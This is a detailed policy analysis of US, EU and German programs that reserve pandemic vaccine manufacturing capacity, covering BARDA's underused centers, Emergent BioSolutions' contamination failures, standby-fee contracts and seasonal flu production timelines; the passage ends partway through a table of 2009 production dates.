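GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes the contracts, under which the government and each site shared the cost of building or refitting the plant. Once BARDA judged a site ready, it could issue task orders (individual orders for work under the standing contract). The contracts called for at least 50 million finished doses within four months of a flu pandemic. The sites also had to train workers and help other companies develop emergency vaccines and drugs, for instance by making small batches for clinical trials. BARDA officials told GAO that this help was what they needed most from the sites.

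Between emergencies, the sites could take commercial work as long as they made their flu capacity available when HHS asked. BARDA expected a mix of outside customers and its own task orders to keep the workers in practice. But the contracts required it to buy only an agreed minimum and let it order more up to a ceiling.

GAO distinguishes capacity, meaning buildings and equipment, from capability, meaning the skilled workers, materials and quality control systems that a plant needs to produce reliably at the right scale. A government can buy capacity once, but workers keep their skills only by using them. The Army's shell plant at Mesquite had the buildings and equipment but lacked the capability.

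BARDA spent about $400 million on setting up the three sites, roughly two-thirds of the total cost, and the sites paid the rest. GAO's figures show how little it then spent on using them:

| Site | Government set-up money | Site's own share | Task orders before the pandemic | Reserving capacity, 2020 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent, Baltimore | $136.7m | $62.0m | $32.1m | $506.4m |
| Texas A&M, College Station | $176.7m | $112.0m | $1.1m | $272.4m |
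| CSL Seqirus, Holly Springs | $89.6m | $30.9m | $0 | $0 |

### Eight years with little work

BARDA issued six task orders before the pandemic, worth $33 million in total, or about $4 million a year. Emergent got five. It made or purified small batches for an Ebola vaccine, a Zika vaccine candidate, an antibody project and a treatment for hemorrhagic fevers, and tested the shelf life of an ingredient that strengthens vaccines. Texas A&M got one order, to transfer the process for an anthrax vaccine. The two sites had work from BARDA at the same time for only 18 months, from April 2016 to September 2017. Holly Springs, which made seasonal flu vaccine, never received an order and left the program by mutual agreement in 2018.

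That year, a joint team from BARDA and the Department of Defense reviewed the sites. Two were using none of their available capacity, and the third was using 7 percent. A similar Pentagon plant in Florida was using about 38 percent, and the reviewers considered even that seriously underused.

Officials from BARDA and one site told GAO that keeping a single facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. Keeping all three ready would therefore cost $90 million to $180 million a year, and BARDA's task orders covered less than 5 percent of that. The roughly $779 million that BARDA spent reserving two sites in 2020 and 2021 would have kept all three ready for about four to nine years.

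Some caution is warranted because the estimate comes from people who stood to gain from a larger budget, and GAO does not break it down into wages, maintenance and practice batches. It is also the total a plant needs, and commercial sales could have covered part of that, as in the break-even formula. But the centers had few customers, so BARDA would have had to pay nearly all of it.

### Why the customers stayed away

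Officials at two of the sites said that outside companies feared being forced out when the government needed the space. Moving a vaccine into a new plant is slow, so a company displaced in an emergency could not quickly resume production elsewhere. BARDA pointed out that the government can put its own orders first at any company under the Defense Production Act, but this is more likely to happen at a plant that exists to serve the government in a pandemic.

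The sites also had no established record of making emergency vaccines and drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Developers that used them risked delays to products that often had little commercial market. Because customers wanted to see a record, it was harder for the sites to win the work they needed to build one.

BARDA could have kept the sites active with its own orders, but it had no money set aside for this. Its officials said they sought sustainment funding, meaning money to keep the sites going, but HHS did not include it in its budgets for fiscal years 2018 to 2020. Research and development money went to other priorities.

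The funding shortage gave BARDA a reason not to find out how ready the sites were, because officially declaring a site ready to serve developers would have obliged it to pay sustainment fees that it could not afford. Officials told GAO that they avoided making the declaration, even though they knew that withholding it damaged relations with the sites. One site said that the lack of funding kept it from hiring a full staff.

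Oversight also suffered, because it is hard to judge what an idle plant can do. BARDA still held meetings and checked that the sites were meeting their contracts, but its audits and visits were more limited when a site had no task order. Two sites said they had proposed projects but could not agree with BARDA on how to proceed. High turnover among BARDA's contracting officers made this worse, because each new officer had to learn the contracts.

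### Reserving the Baltimore plant

In 2020 BARDA reserved capacity at Emergent and Texas A&M without inviting other manufacturers to bid. According to Citeline's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed*, the agency wanted to secure the space before private companies could take it.

Emergent's order, signed in May 2020, was worth $628 million, including a reservation fee of $27 million a month. Its chief executive, Robert Kramer, told Congress he believed the company had received the fee even in months when it made no vaccine, according to the transcript of the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Examining Emergent BioSolutions' Failure to Protect Public Health and Public Funds* (2021). Two months of fees came to $54 million, close to the top of the estimate for keeping a site ready for a whole year, though the comparison is inexact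 because the fee also compensated Emergent for turning away other work. A Select Subcommittee staff memo reports that Emergent's executives acknowledged that the fees were one of the main reasons for its high profit margins in 2020.

The fee paid for manufacturing space but no vaccine. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, which were developing COVID-19 vaccines, signed their own manufacturing contracts with Emergent, worth $482 million and $174 million respectively. Emergent would make the drug substance, the active ingredient in bulk, and other plants would put it into vials.

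As early as April 2020, the government had reason to doubt that Emergent's plant was ready to make vaccines. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, gives the fullest account. That April, BARDA's auditors found substantial evidence that the plant was not following good manufacturing practice, the FDA's minimum rules for making medicines. The same month, FDA inspectors found that employees lacked training for their specific tasks and that the plant did not adequately separate areas to prevent mix-ups. In June, the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial operations.

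Sean Kirk, the executive in charge of manufacturing, agreed in private. He wrote to a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement" and that senior executives had heard the same warning for a few years. Emergent nevertheless began making AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July, before it had fixed all the problems. The company told HHS that summer that most of its temporary employees had little or no experience in pharmaceuticals.

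### How the vaccines became contaminated

In October and November 2020, Emergent abandoned or rejected seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine because microbes had got into them. AstraZeneca sent staff to help and concluded that poor cleaning was part of the cause. In December, microbial contamination and equipment failure ruined about 30 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

Each vaccine uses a different modified virus, which the plant grows in living cells, so a trace of one virus can spoil a batch of the other vaccine. In March 2021, a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine gave an abnormal test result, which further testing traced to AstraZeneca's virus. The batch was equivalent to about 15 million doses, none of which reached patients. Kramer testified that Emergent's own quality checks had caught the problem, but the staff report credits Johnson & Johnson.

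FDA inspectors spent nine days at the plant in April. Their findings, which the Select Subcommittee published, describe several ways the virus could have traveled. Security footage showed employees carrying unsealed bags of waste from one vaccine area through the warehouse, which held raw materials for the other vaccine. They dragged some bags across the floor and pressed others down by hand.

People also moved between the areas, and anyone who entered both on the same day had to change clothes, shower and record it. One worker entered both areas on 19 days but recorded only one shower. Emergent had investigated the contamination and identified a batch of growth medium (the liquid that feeds the cells) as the most likely source. But it had not considered the worker who weighed the ingredients for that batch, although the plant's records showed that this person had been in both vaccine areas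 earlier the same day. The inspectors did not prove which route the virus took, and they found no assurance that other batches were clean.

They also found that the equipment for decontaminating waste was too small. Emergent had not checked whether the equipment could handle the extra waste before bringing one of the vaccines into the building.

### The doses lost and the end of the contract

HHS ended production of AstraZeneca's vaccine at Emergent's plant and paused production of Johnson & Johnson's from April to July 2021. That April, Woodcock and Marks, two FDA leaders, stated that the agency had not yet authorized the plant to supply the American market. Emergent resumed production in August, making only Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

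Emergent made 15 batches between the restart and February 2022, and none was usable. Six failed early on. The other nine, equal to about 135 million doses, were still awaiting clearance when House staff published their report in May. In August, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, announced that these doses would also have to be destroyed. Inspectors from the European Union, Canada and South Africa had all found the plant below their standards that year.

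| What happened to the vaccine | Approximate doses |
|---|---|
| Made before the pause and released by the FDA | 180 million |
| Made before the pause and destroyed for poor quality | 240 million |
| Made before the pause and expired in quarantine | 60 million |
| Made after the restart and rejected by May 2022 | 90 million |
| Made after the restart and rejected by August 2022 | 135 million |

About a quarter of the vaccine was usable. The loss of 525 million doses is approximate because it includes batches that Emergent abandoned partway through. The well-known mix-up of two viruses was a small part of the trouble, since the single batch in which tests confirmed it accounts for about 3 percent of the lost doses.

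The 180 million good doses were more than three times the 50 million the original contracts called for, but they came far too late to count as a surge. Kramer conceded in May 2021, almost ten months after production started, that no vaccine from the plant was yet available in the United States. Some of the doses the FDA eventually cleared were donated to other countries.

HHS and Emergent ended the contract in November 2021. HHS could have terminated it for default but settled to avoid a long legal fight. It did not ask for its money back because some of the vaccine had been usable. House staff, citing HHS, put the total it paid at $330 million, while GAO counts $506 million in payments for reserving capacity. Reserving the two sites cost about $600 million using the lower figure, or $779 million using GAO's.

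### Whether underuse or bad management was to blame

Emergent first points to the missing task orders. Kramer told Congress that the company had invested more than $200 million of its own money, but that the government had persistently given the plant less work than it needed. (GAO lists only $62 million as Emergent's share of the set-up contract, so the larger figure presumably includes spending outside it.) At the end of 2019, the plant had about 100 employees and was still almost a year from being licensed. It then had to bring in two new vaccines within months, which Kramer said normally takes one to two years.

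Kramer also said that the government had decided to have both vaccines made in the same building. In its reply to the inspectors, Emergent (2021) wrote that it had already agreed to work for Johnson & Johnson when the government reserved the remaining space and directed it to give that space to AstraZeneca. This largely supports Kramer, but the same letter shows that Emergent was not a reluctant participant, since it had been negotiating to make a second company's vaccine before the government stepped in.

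BARDA also blames underuse. Its officials told GAO that a plant in regular production would have had tested quality systems and experienced staff, and that making small batches for trials had not prepared the sites for commercial production. Audit findings at Texas A&M offer some support for this, including inconsistent record-keeping at its main subcontractor and departures from procedure in assessing risks. A common cause is plausible because the two organizations were managed separately and both struggled with quality after years of little work.

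Underuse alone does not explain the disaster at Emergent's Baltimore plant. Emergent had received 97 percent of the money that BARDA spent on task orders before the pandemic, so if underuse were the only problem, it should have been better prepared than the Texas site, which had no comparable disaster.

Much of the documented trouble at the Baltimore plant is hard to blame on a lack of orders. An outside consultant warned Emergent in November 2020 that work there broke manufacturing rules. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed yellow tags marking a possible quality problem from two containers of vaccine, and they put the tags back that evening. Johnson & Johnson's representatives later told House staff that this had changed their view of Emergent from a company that lacked capability to one guilty of misconduct.

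The restart weakens Emergent's case even more. By then the company was making one vaccine instead of two, had hired new quality managers, and had promised that outside experts would certify every batch. Its employees had been doing the work for over a year. The plant still produced nothing usable, and European inspectors reported that contamination was not under control.

Officials made serious mistakes too. Peter Marks, who was in charge of vaccines at the FDA, admitted the agency had assumed too much from Emergent's past experience. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official responsible for emergency preparedness at the time, said nobody had told him about the regulators' findings before BARDA awarded the contract.

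Neither of the main investigations is neutral. One party's staff wrote the House report, which stresses that the other party's administration awarded the contract. GAO has no partisan stake, but its explanation of the failure relies heavily on BARDA officials, who had overseen the program and wanted more money for its successor. The emails and inspection records are stronger evidence than either investigation's summary of them.

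On that evidence, underuse explains why the plant was unprepared in April 2020, but Emergent's managers were mainly responsible for what followed. They knew the quality systems were weak and went ahead before fixing them. Underuse probably also hid the problem. If the plant had been making commercial batches since the mid-2010s, its customers and the FDA would have had many chances to find it before a pandemic.

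A larger standby fee alone would not have prevented this. Emergent's contract in 2020 already required it to keep the reserved space ready for production that met the rules, and BARDA paid the monthly fee for most of a year even though its own auditors had found that the plant was not ready. To buy capability, a government has to order real batches in quiet years, have someone independent check them, and stop paying if they fail.

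### BioMaP, the successor program

HHS announced in 2022 that it was ending the centers program. Its replacement, the Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing Preparedness Consortium (BioMaP), formed in September 2023. BARDA, which had supported a few dedicated plants, now invites the consortium's members to propose projects. Members can include companies, universities and nonprofits.

BARDA hoped to attract large manufacturers whose ordinary business would keep their workers in practice, so that the government would pay for less of that practice. It uses a flexible contract called an other transaction agreement, which spares companies many of the usual federal rules on accounting and audits. But these agreements take more skill to manage, and in August 2022 only 13 of BARDA's roughly 80 contracting officers had authority to handle them.

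BARDA's new goal was far more ambitious than the old one: to be able to make enough vaccine for the whole American population within 130 days of identifying a threat, and for the world within 200.

Companies were unconvinced and told BARDA they could not afford to leave production lines unused without being paid. Officials at one of the old centers predicted that a consortium without regular orders would exist mainly on paper. According to Citeline's *Consortium Costs Debated As BARDA, Industry Discuss Plans For Next Pandemic Response*, BARDA and the industry discussed both sustainment fees and commercial work that the government could interrupt. The law firm Perkins Coie describes another idea, a program of probably annual exercises called BioMaP-X, to check that supply chains were ready and maintain a warm base of manufacturers. Exercises that included production would address the main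 weakness of the old centers, which went years without a realistic test.

#### What BioMaP has paid for

The BioMaP-Consortium (2024) announced the first awards that July, for making the ingredients of essential medicines in the United States. Ginkgo Bioworks later won a contract worth up to $22.2 million to improve the manufacture of antibodies against the Ebola and Sudan viruses, according to PharmaSource's *Ginkgo Bioworks Awarded $22.2 Million BARDA Contract to Strengthen U.S. Biomanufacturing*. In 2026, BARDA requested proposals to make antimicrobial drugs and large-volume injectable fluids at commercial scale (*Production of Drug Substances and Drug Products at Commercial Scale*, 2026). That August, it sought suppliers to hold stocks of active ingredients (*Ensuring American Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Resilience through Vendor Managed Inventory (VMI) Capabilities*, 2026).

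BARDA's August 2024 request, *Sustainment of N95 Respirator Manufacturing Capacity*, comes closest to a warm line, but it concerned masks. BARDA has also sought to move production of vaccines against Ebola-like viruses to American contract manufacturers. EverGlade's *BARDA's RPP to Onshore Vaccine Manufacturing for Viral Hemorrhagic Fevers* reports that this project would last at most 30 months and depended on funding from Congress. Such a project can establish a process in a new plant, but someone else must find the plant regular work once the project ends.

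These projects may well make American medicine supplies more secure, but they provide little evidence that BioMaP could supply a new vaccine to the whole country in 130 days. BARDA has not published a production test near that scale.

GAO has closed its main recommendation, which was for HHS to plan systematically for the risks that caused the old program to fail. It did so because BARDA had shown it, by May 2026, a risk management guide and a tool that BioMaP's managers use to track problems. Officials can use the tool to see that a plant lacks work or money, but they still need a budget to respond.

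#### The money available in 2026

BioMaP began without a dedicated budget. A 2021 White House plan proposed $81.7 billion for pandemic preparedness, and BARDA officials said $10 billion to $13 billion of it would go to manufacturing, including BioMaP. In early 2023, GAO reported that BARDA was still waiting for funding before drawing up a formal budget.

The gap between plans and budgets remained wide in 2026. In July, the *PHEMCE Multiyear Budget* (2026) from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that contains BARDA, estimated that BARDA needed $13.7 billion for all its work in fiscal year 2027. That figure reflects what officials think they need, not what they expect to get. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) requested only $3.3 billion for all of ASPR that year. It proposed cutting BARDA's advanced research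 by $290 million, to $654 million, and ending a $10 million budget line for "Disease X", the name for a future epidemic from an unknown germ.

The same request included $327 million to run a national reserve of active drug ingredients, an increase of $325 million. The reserve could protect patients from shortages of existing medicines, but to make a vaccine against a new virus, the country would need a plant and staff who already knew how to run it.

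## Standby fees for vaccine makers in the European Union and Germany

The European Union and Germany pay vaccine makers a yearly fee to keep part of their existing factories available for a pandemic. The companies own the factories and go on making other products there until a government calls on the reserved share. This avoids a problem at the American centers, which had too little ordinary work to keep their staff in practice. But the reserve lasts only as long as the companies want to keep the factories. In 2026 BioNTech, the best-known member of Germany's reserve, decided to close three German sites.

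The Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a European Commission department created in 2021, is responsible for the EU scheme, EU FAB. The European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA) signs the contracts. In June 2023, HaDEA announced four contractors with a combined capacity of 325 million doses a year (*Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response*, 2023). Two of the four are pairs of companies that bid jointly, so six companies take part. Germany had signed five contracts of its own a year earlier.

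### The phases of a reservation contract

Both schemes have a readiness phase between emergencies and a production phase during them. The German contracts add a qualification phase at the start, which gives companies up to two years to become ready. The fullest public account of the German terms is the government's answer to questions from an opposition party, in Deutscher Bundestag's *Aufgaben des neu errichteten Zentrums für Pandemie-Impfstoffe und Therapeutika* (2022). To qualify, a company must:

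- have the capacity to make at least 80 million doses a year;
- carry out the core production steps in its own German plants;
- secure critical supplies, either from a network of suppliers in Germany and the EU or from its own stocks;
- be able to start deliveries in the fourth month after the government orders a vaccine.

The readiness phase then lasts five years. *Germany Inks COVID-19 Vaccine Deal With CureVac, GSK Until 2029* reports that one of the five contractors, a partnership between the German firm CureVac and Britain's GSK, was to start receiving its yearly standby fee only after the setup period. This condition keeps the government from paying for a plant that isn't ready, the mistake BARDA made with Emergent.

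During readiness, EU FAB companies must keep their facilities up to date and their staff trained, monitor their supply chains, and stockpile materials where necessary. They can still use the reserved capacity for their regular business. Holmquist explains in the HERA presentation *Manufacturing capacities for pandemic preparedness* that the fee pays for their readiness to switch when the order comes. German contractors follow a preparedness plan that covers raw materials, production lines and personnel, and they need official approval to change it, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *FAQ*.

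After the EU recognizes a public health emergency, the Commission selects one or more vaccines and signs supply contracts for them. It activates the EU FAB factories and sends a manufacturing call only after signing those contracts. The standby fee buys priority access to production, and the doses cost extra.

Germany has less to negotiate in an emergency because its contracts already contain terms for production and delivery. The government can at any time order either an approved vaccine or one still in development. Its first order must be for at least 40 million doses, and it can order up to 400 million a year from each contractor, five times the capacity each must reserve. But the government told parliament it could not predict the price.

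When the emergency ends, EU FAB returns to the readiness phase. Under the German contracts, a company that cannot get the chosen vaccine approved within a year of the first order stops production as soon as possible and returns to readiness.

Germany's auditor is the Center for Pandemic Vaccines and Therapeutics (ZEPAI), which can also send an independent third party. ZEPAI is part of the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the federal agency that tests vaccines and clears batches for use. The opposition asked how the institute could remain objective about vaccines whose production it was also managing. The government replied that it had separated the two functions and that contract audits do not replace the regulator's own inspections. The conflict of interest is a fair concern, but having both functions in one institute makes regulators' warnings more likely to reach the people in charge of the contracts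 than they were in Emergent's case.

### What the EU pays for each reserved dose

Official documents differ on whether EU FAB costs €160 million a year or €160 million in total. HaDEA's *EU4Health call to guarantee a fast response to future health emergencies* (2022) gives the figure as a yearly budget, as does Holmquist. A factsheet for the same call, the European Commission's *EU FAB* (2022), gives it as the overall budget. HaDEA's *Area of action 1* lists a maximum of €160 million for a framework contract running from March 2023 to March 2031, which would average €20 million a year.

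The individual contracts show that the yearly figure is right. HaDEA's *Contracts* lists four that the agency signed in June 2024, each for 12 months:

| Contractor | Type of vaccine | Fee for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | €107.1m |
| Bilthoven Biologicals | Viral vector | €26.3m |
| CZ Vaccines and Reig Jofre | Protein | €17.6m |
| HIPRA | Protein | €9.0m |
| Total | | €160.0m |

These contracts alone would have used up a €160 million limit for all eight years, yet in 2025 the Commission still planned to keep the scheme going until 2027. The cost of holding the reserve is therefore:

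Yearly fee per reserved dose = €160 million / 325 million doses = about €0.49

If the EU kept the scheme for the full eight years at the same price, it would pay €1.28 billion, or just under €4 for each dose of yearly capacity, before buying any vaccine. The cost per dose may differ greatly between types of vaccine. Pfizer receives two-thirds of the money, but HaDEA's list does not show how many of the 325 million doses each company reserves.

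The EU's yearly fee is roughly equal to the officials' upper estimate of what the United States would have paid to keep its three underused centers ready. The EU gets far more nominal capacity for its money, presumably because sales of other products already cover many of the factories' fixed costs.

The reserve could not supply even one dose per person in a year for the EU's population of about 450 million. HaDEA says the reserve is meant to cover the first phase of an emergency, before the rest of the industry has increased production.

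### Whether EU FAB continues after 2027

The contracts run for four years and can be extended twice, up to a maximum of eight years, according to the Asociación Española de Vacunología's *Tres farmacéuticas españolas distinguidas como fabricantes de vacunas en la Unión Europea*. This explains why HaDEA gives an end date of 2031 while the European Commission's *HERA work plan for 2025* (2025) gives 2027. EU4Health, the health program that pays for the contracts, also ends in 2027, so an extension would need money from the EU's next long-term budget. No decision to extend them had surfaced by early December 2026.

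Money was already tight in 2025. The work plan warned that a cut to EU4Health would force HERA to scale back some activities, and that its stockpiling funds had run out. It put the cut at €1 million, almost certainly an error for €1 billion, because €1 million would be too little to matter in a program with a budget of €5.3 billion. Even so, the Commission promised to keep supporting EU FAB and to consider extending it to protective equipment, laboratory reagents and possibly medicines.

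HERA has since invited bids for a pilot in which manufacturers would hold stocks of examination gloves and face masks for the EU for three years. Whenever the EU bought from a stock, the manufacturer would have to refill it or reserve an equal amount of production capacity. This design suits masks because the same mask works against many diseases. The EU cannot stockpile a vaccine against a virus that has not yet appeared, so it can only reserve the capacity to make one.

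### Germany's reserve since 2022

Germany signed five contracts on May 3, 2022, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Pandemic Preparedness Contracts Signed for Rapid Availability of Vaccines* (2022). They were with BioNTech; CureVac and GSK; Wacker and CordenPharma; Celonic; and IDT Biologika. Together, the contracts were to reserve 400 million doses a year. Three were for mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions into the body's cells. The other two were for vector vaccines, which use a modified virus to deliver the instructions, or protein vaccines, which contain a piece of the germ itself.

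The German government budgeted up to €2.86 billion through 2029. The yearly limit rose from €156 million in 2023 to €605 million in 2025 and 2026, when all five companies should have been ready. In those two years the limit is €1.51 per reserved dose, about three times what the EU pays.

The two prices are not strictly comparable, because the German figure is a spending limit and the EU figure comes from signed contracts. Germany also asked for more, setting a delivery deadline and requiring the core production steps to take place on its territory, which ruled out cheaper capacity elsewhere in Europe.

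By May 2024 the official list had shrunk to BioNTech, IDT Biologika and the Wacker partnership, with capacity for 160 million doses of mRNA vaccine and 80 million of vector vaccine. The list no longer included CureVac, GSK, Celonic or any capacity for protein vaccines.

No official explanation for the two departures has surfaced. The timing suggests a link to qualification, since the two years allowed for it had just ended. The companies may have failed to meet the conditions or decided that the fee was not worth the cost of meeting them. When CureVac and GSK announced their contract in April 2022, they expected to give Germany access to 80 million doses until 2029, according to Bionity's *CureVac and GSK Enter into Pandemic Preparedness Contract with German Government* (2022). But CureVac had abandoned its first COVID-19 vaccine in 2021 after poor trial results, and in July 2024 it gave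 GSK full rights to their joint flu and COVID-19 vaccines, according to CureVac (2024). That deal came after the official list had shrunk, so it cannot by itself explain CureVac's absence, though the partners may already have been negotiating it.

The amount Germany has paid is not public either. If spending fell in line with capacity, the three remaining contracts would have cost at most about €363 million a year in 2025 and 2026.

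### BioNTech's factory closures

BioNTech completed its purchase of CureVac in December 2025, according to BioNTech (2025). The purchase did not shrink the official reserve, because CureVac had already left it. A more important change came in May 2026, when BioNTech announced that it would close or sell CureVac's site in Tübingen, its own sites in Marburg and Idar-Oberstein, and a factory in Singapore. The Marburg site makes mRNA for vaccines. DW reported that, according to a spokeswoman, BioNTech would produce its last doses in Germany during 2026. Its American partner, Pfizer, will take over production.

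BioNTech spent several months looking for buyers for the three German sites and found none, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Keine Käufer gefunden*. Tübingen will close at the end of 2027, Marburg in early 2028 and Idar-Oberstein at the end of 2028. The company blamed underused factories and excess capacity, and said it wanted to save money and concentrate on cancer medicine.

The closures need not break the German contract. BioNTech said it expected no effect on its contractual obligations, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *BioNTech to close sites in Germany, Singapore impacting 1,860 jobs*. For a company that was ready from the start, a five-year term from April 2022 ends in spring 2027. *State pays, corporation cashes in*, an article on the marketing website Xpert.Digital, puts the expiry in the first quarter of 2027, which is close enough to be plausible. The Marburg plant should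 therefore outlast the contract. But after it makes the last German doses in 2026, it will spend the remaining months without the vaccine production that was supposed to keep its workers in practice.

Germany and BioNTech could agree to extend the contract by one year up to three times. An extension would be hard to reconcile with closing Marburg, since the core steps must take place in BioNTech's own German plants. If BioNTech leaves, the reserve falls to 160 million doses, 40 percent of what Germany planned in 2022. Wacker and CordenPharma would supply half of those doses as mRNA vaccine, and IDT Biologika would supply the other half as vector vaccine. All three companies make products for other firms, so Germany would also need a vaccine developer willing to share its process with them.

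The German government said other companies could make up for the lost production (Seythal, 2026, *Germany says vaccine supply secure despite BioNTech production loss*). But the economist Sebastian Dullien warned that letting companies choose production sites on business grounds alone can cause bottlenecks in a crisis (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *BioNTech Factory Closures Spark Concerns Over EU Supplies Amid Trade Tensions*). The two positions are compatible. Demand for COVID-19 vaccine has fallen for years, so Pfizer can probably meet today's orders easily, but this does not show that Europe could meet the demand of a new pandemic.

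Sassmannshausen expects Pfizer to use its existing European factories for the extra work. Pfizer's plants in Ireland and Belgium also hold all of EU FAB's mRNA reserve. More regular production would help keep workers at those plants in practice, but it would make Europe even more reliant on one company.

### How far ordinary production keeps a reserve alive

Regular production gives a factory the practice and outside scrutiny that Emergent's Baltimore plant lacked. This is most useful when the everyday product resembles the emergency one. Bilthoven Biologicals, which reserves capacity for vector vaccines, is best known for polio vaccine and also makes a treatment for bladder cancer. Making these products keeps its quality systems and filling lines in use, but gives staff little experience with viral vectors. A partnership that began in June 2023 may help. The Dutch company Batavia Biosciences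 now makes viral vaccines and vectors in one of Bilthoven's facilities, according to Utrecht Science Park's *Bilthoven Biologicals in Pandemic Preparedness Contract by European Commission*.

Relying on ordinary production also makes the reserve fragile, because the sales that keep its cost down can collapse. The payment needed to keep a plant solvent would then rise sharply, but a fee in a multi-year contract may not. BioNTech expects its closures to save about €500 million a year. Split equally, Germany's peak budget would have given each of the five contractors €121 million, less than a quarter of those savings. The comparison is rough because the savings include Singapore and a site that makes cell therapies, but it suggests that a fee on the German scale could not have kept the network open once demand for COVID-19 vaccine had gone.

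This kind of collapse is likely to recur, because a pandemic leads companies to build factories for one product and demand for it falls when the pandemic ends. Governments that reserve part of those factories are relying on a business that is about to shrink. A contractor that earns its income from routine vaccines should be a steadier partner than one that expanded for a single emergency.

Activating a contract would also displace whatever the reserved lines were making. Bilthoven, for example, might have to delay work for other customers or, if the products share equipment, some of its polio vaccine. Public descriptions of the contracts do not specify who would pay for the disruption. Campaigners also object to the priority right. Mohga Kamal-Yanni of the People's Vaccine Alliance said developing countries had been sent to the back of the line during COVID-19 and that the EU seemed to be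 planning to do it again, according to Zawya's *EU secures vaccine deals with Pfizer and others for future pandemic*.

### What else an emergency would require

Neither reserve can do much until somebody has developed a promising vaccine. Germany's delivery deadline runs from the government's order, not from the start of the outbreak. If the government waits until regulators approve a vaccine before ordering, the first doses will come in the fourth month after approval. Ordering about three months before approval could make them ready almost as soon as regulators finish, but the government may have to destroy the doses if the vaccine fails. It also cannot order too early, because production stops if the vaccine has not been approved within a year.

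The fourth-month deadline is hard to meet for a factory that has never made the vaccine in question. An mRNA plant may be able to switch much faster than the one to two years that Emergent's chief executive called normal, because different mRNA vaccines are made in largely the same way. But almost two years after the contracts were signed, the 2025 work plan still listed technology transfer, the handover of a vaccine's production process to another factory, among the areas where HERA intended to improve EU FAB's readiness.

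Capacity for one type of vaccine is also mostly useless for another. If the only successful vaccine were a vector vaccine, Germany could use 80 million of the 240 million doses on its 2024 list, and if it were a protein vaccine, it could use none. EU FAB is better protected because it covers all three types, but most of its money goes to mRNA. The EU is in effect paying for several types of capacity and expects to use only some of them, so the real holding cost per usable dose is higher than €0.49. If half of the capacity suited the successful vaccine, the cost would be €0.98.

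Materials could run short even if every factory were ready. The European and German contractors would need filters, sterile bags, glass vials and other supplies at the same time as every other vaccine maker. Germany requires its contractors to secure critical supplies, but a supplier might promise the same spare output to several customers, as rocket motor makers could. Stocks held by the contractors themselves are safer, but materials expire, so the factories would have to use and replace them regularly.

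Coordination between the two schemes could reveal such double counting. HERA officials visited ZEPAI in December 2025 to discuss how the German and EU contracts might support each other, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *ZEPAI Welcomes HERA Delegation for Exchange on the Future of Pandemic Preparedness*. ZEPAI is also building a network of European factories for the European Vaccines Hub, a consortium that HERA has funded since 2025. The network might eventually make antibodies as well as vaccines.

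Neither the Commission nor the German government has reported activating its reserve or making a contractor produce an unfamiliar vaccine as a test. HERA held tabletop exercises in 2024, but these rehearsed officials' decisions, not factory work. The only published audit result is from Bilthoven, which announced that it had received a positive progress report after an October 2023 audit of work still under way. A drafting note in Dutch, apparently left in the announcement by mistake, gives June 2024 as the completion date for a new production plant and filling line.

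A more convincing test would give each contractor a vaccine that another company had developed and measure the time from the order to the first batch fit for release. Making the batch would cost money and displace some regular production, but it would show whether Germany's fourth-month deadline is realistic.

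## Seasonal flu vaccine production as the base for pandemic supply

Flu vaccine makers go through something close to that test every year. Flu viruses mutate quickly, so manufacturers regularly have to grow new strains, prove that the vaccine is strong enough and ship it before winter. Regulators, egg farmers and filling plants get the same practice, and sales of ordinary flu shots pay for it. In a pandemic, most of the vaccine would come from the factories that make seasonal vaccine, according to *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2023*, a World Health Organization (WHO) survey by Taaffe, Goldin and colleagues.

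The 2009 flu pandemic tested the use of seasonal vaccine factories for pandemic supply. The factories switched to making vaccine against the new virus without a contamination disaster like Emergent's, and the first American doses were only about three weeks late. But few people could get the vaccine before infections peaked.

### How a seasonal line switches to a pandemic strain

Most flu vaccine factories grow the virus in fertilized chicken eggs. A laboratory first combines the new virus with a standard vaccine strain to make a seed virus that should grow well in eggs. Each manufacturer adapts the seed to its own process, grows it in bulk, kills the virus and purifies it. Some plants use animal cells instead of eggs. A third method, recombinant production, needs only the virus's genetic sequence. It can produce purified antigen, the ingredient that provokes an immune response, in 38 days,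 but slow testing and licensing can use up the time saved.

The vaccine then has to pass a potency test, which measures how much of a key viral protein it contains. The test requires sheep antibodies that take 8 to 12 weeks to produce, so laboratories start making them while the factories are still working on the seed. A sterility test takes about two weeks. Finally, filling lines put the vaccine into vials, syringes or nasal sprayers.

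WHO's standard schedule allows about 20 weeks to the first doses. PCAST's *Report to the President on Reengineering the Influenza Vaccine Production Enterprise* (2010), a review by the White House's outside science advisers, gives the dates for 2009:

| Step | Dates in 2009 | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare and send out the seed virus | April 27 to May 26 | 4 weeks |
| Improve its growth in eggs | May 26 to late June | 4 to 5 weeks |
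| Make the first bulk vaccine | Late June to early September | 10 weeks |
| Test its potency | Early September to September 18 | 2 weeks |
| Fill and package the first lots | September 18 to 30 | 2 weeks |
| Prepare the sheep antibodies (in parallel) | May 26 to August 12 | 11 weeks |

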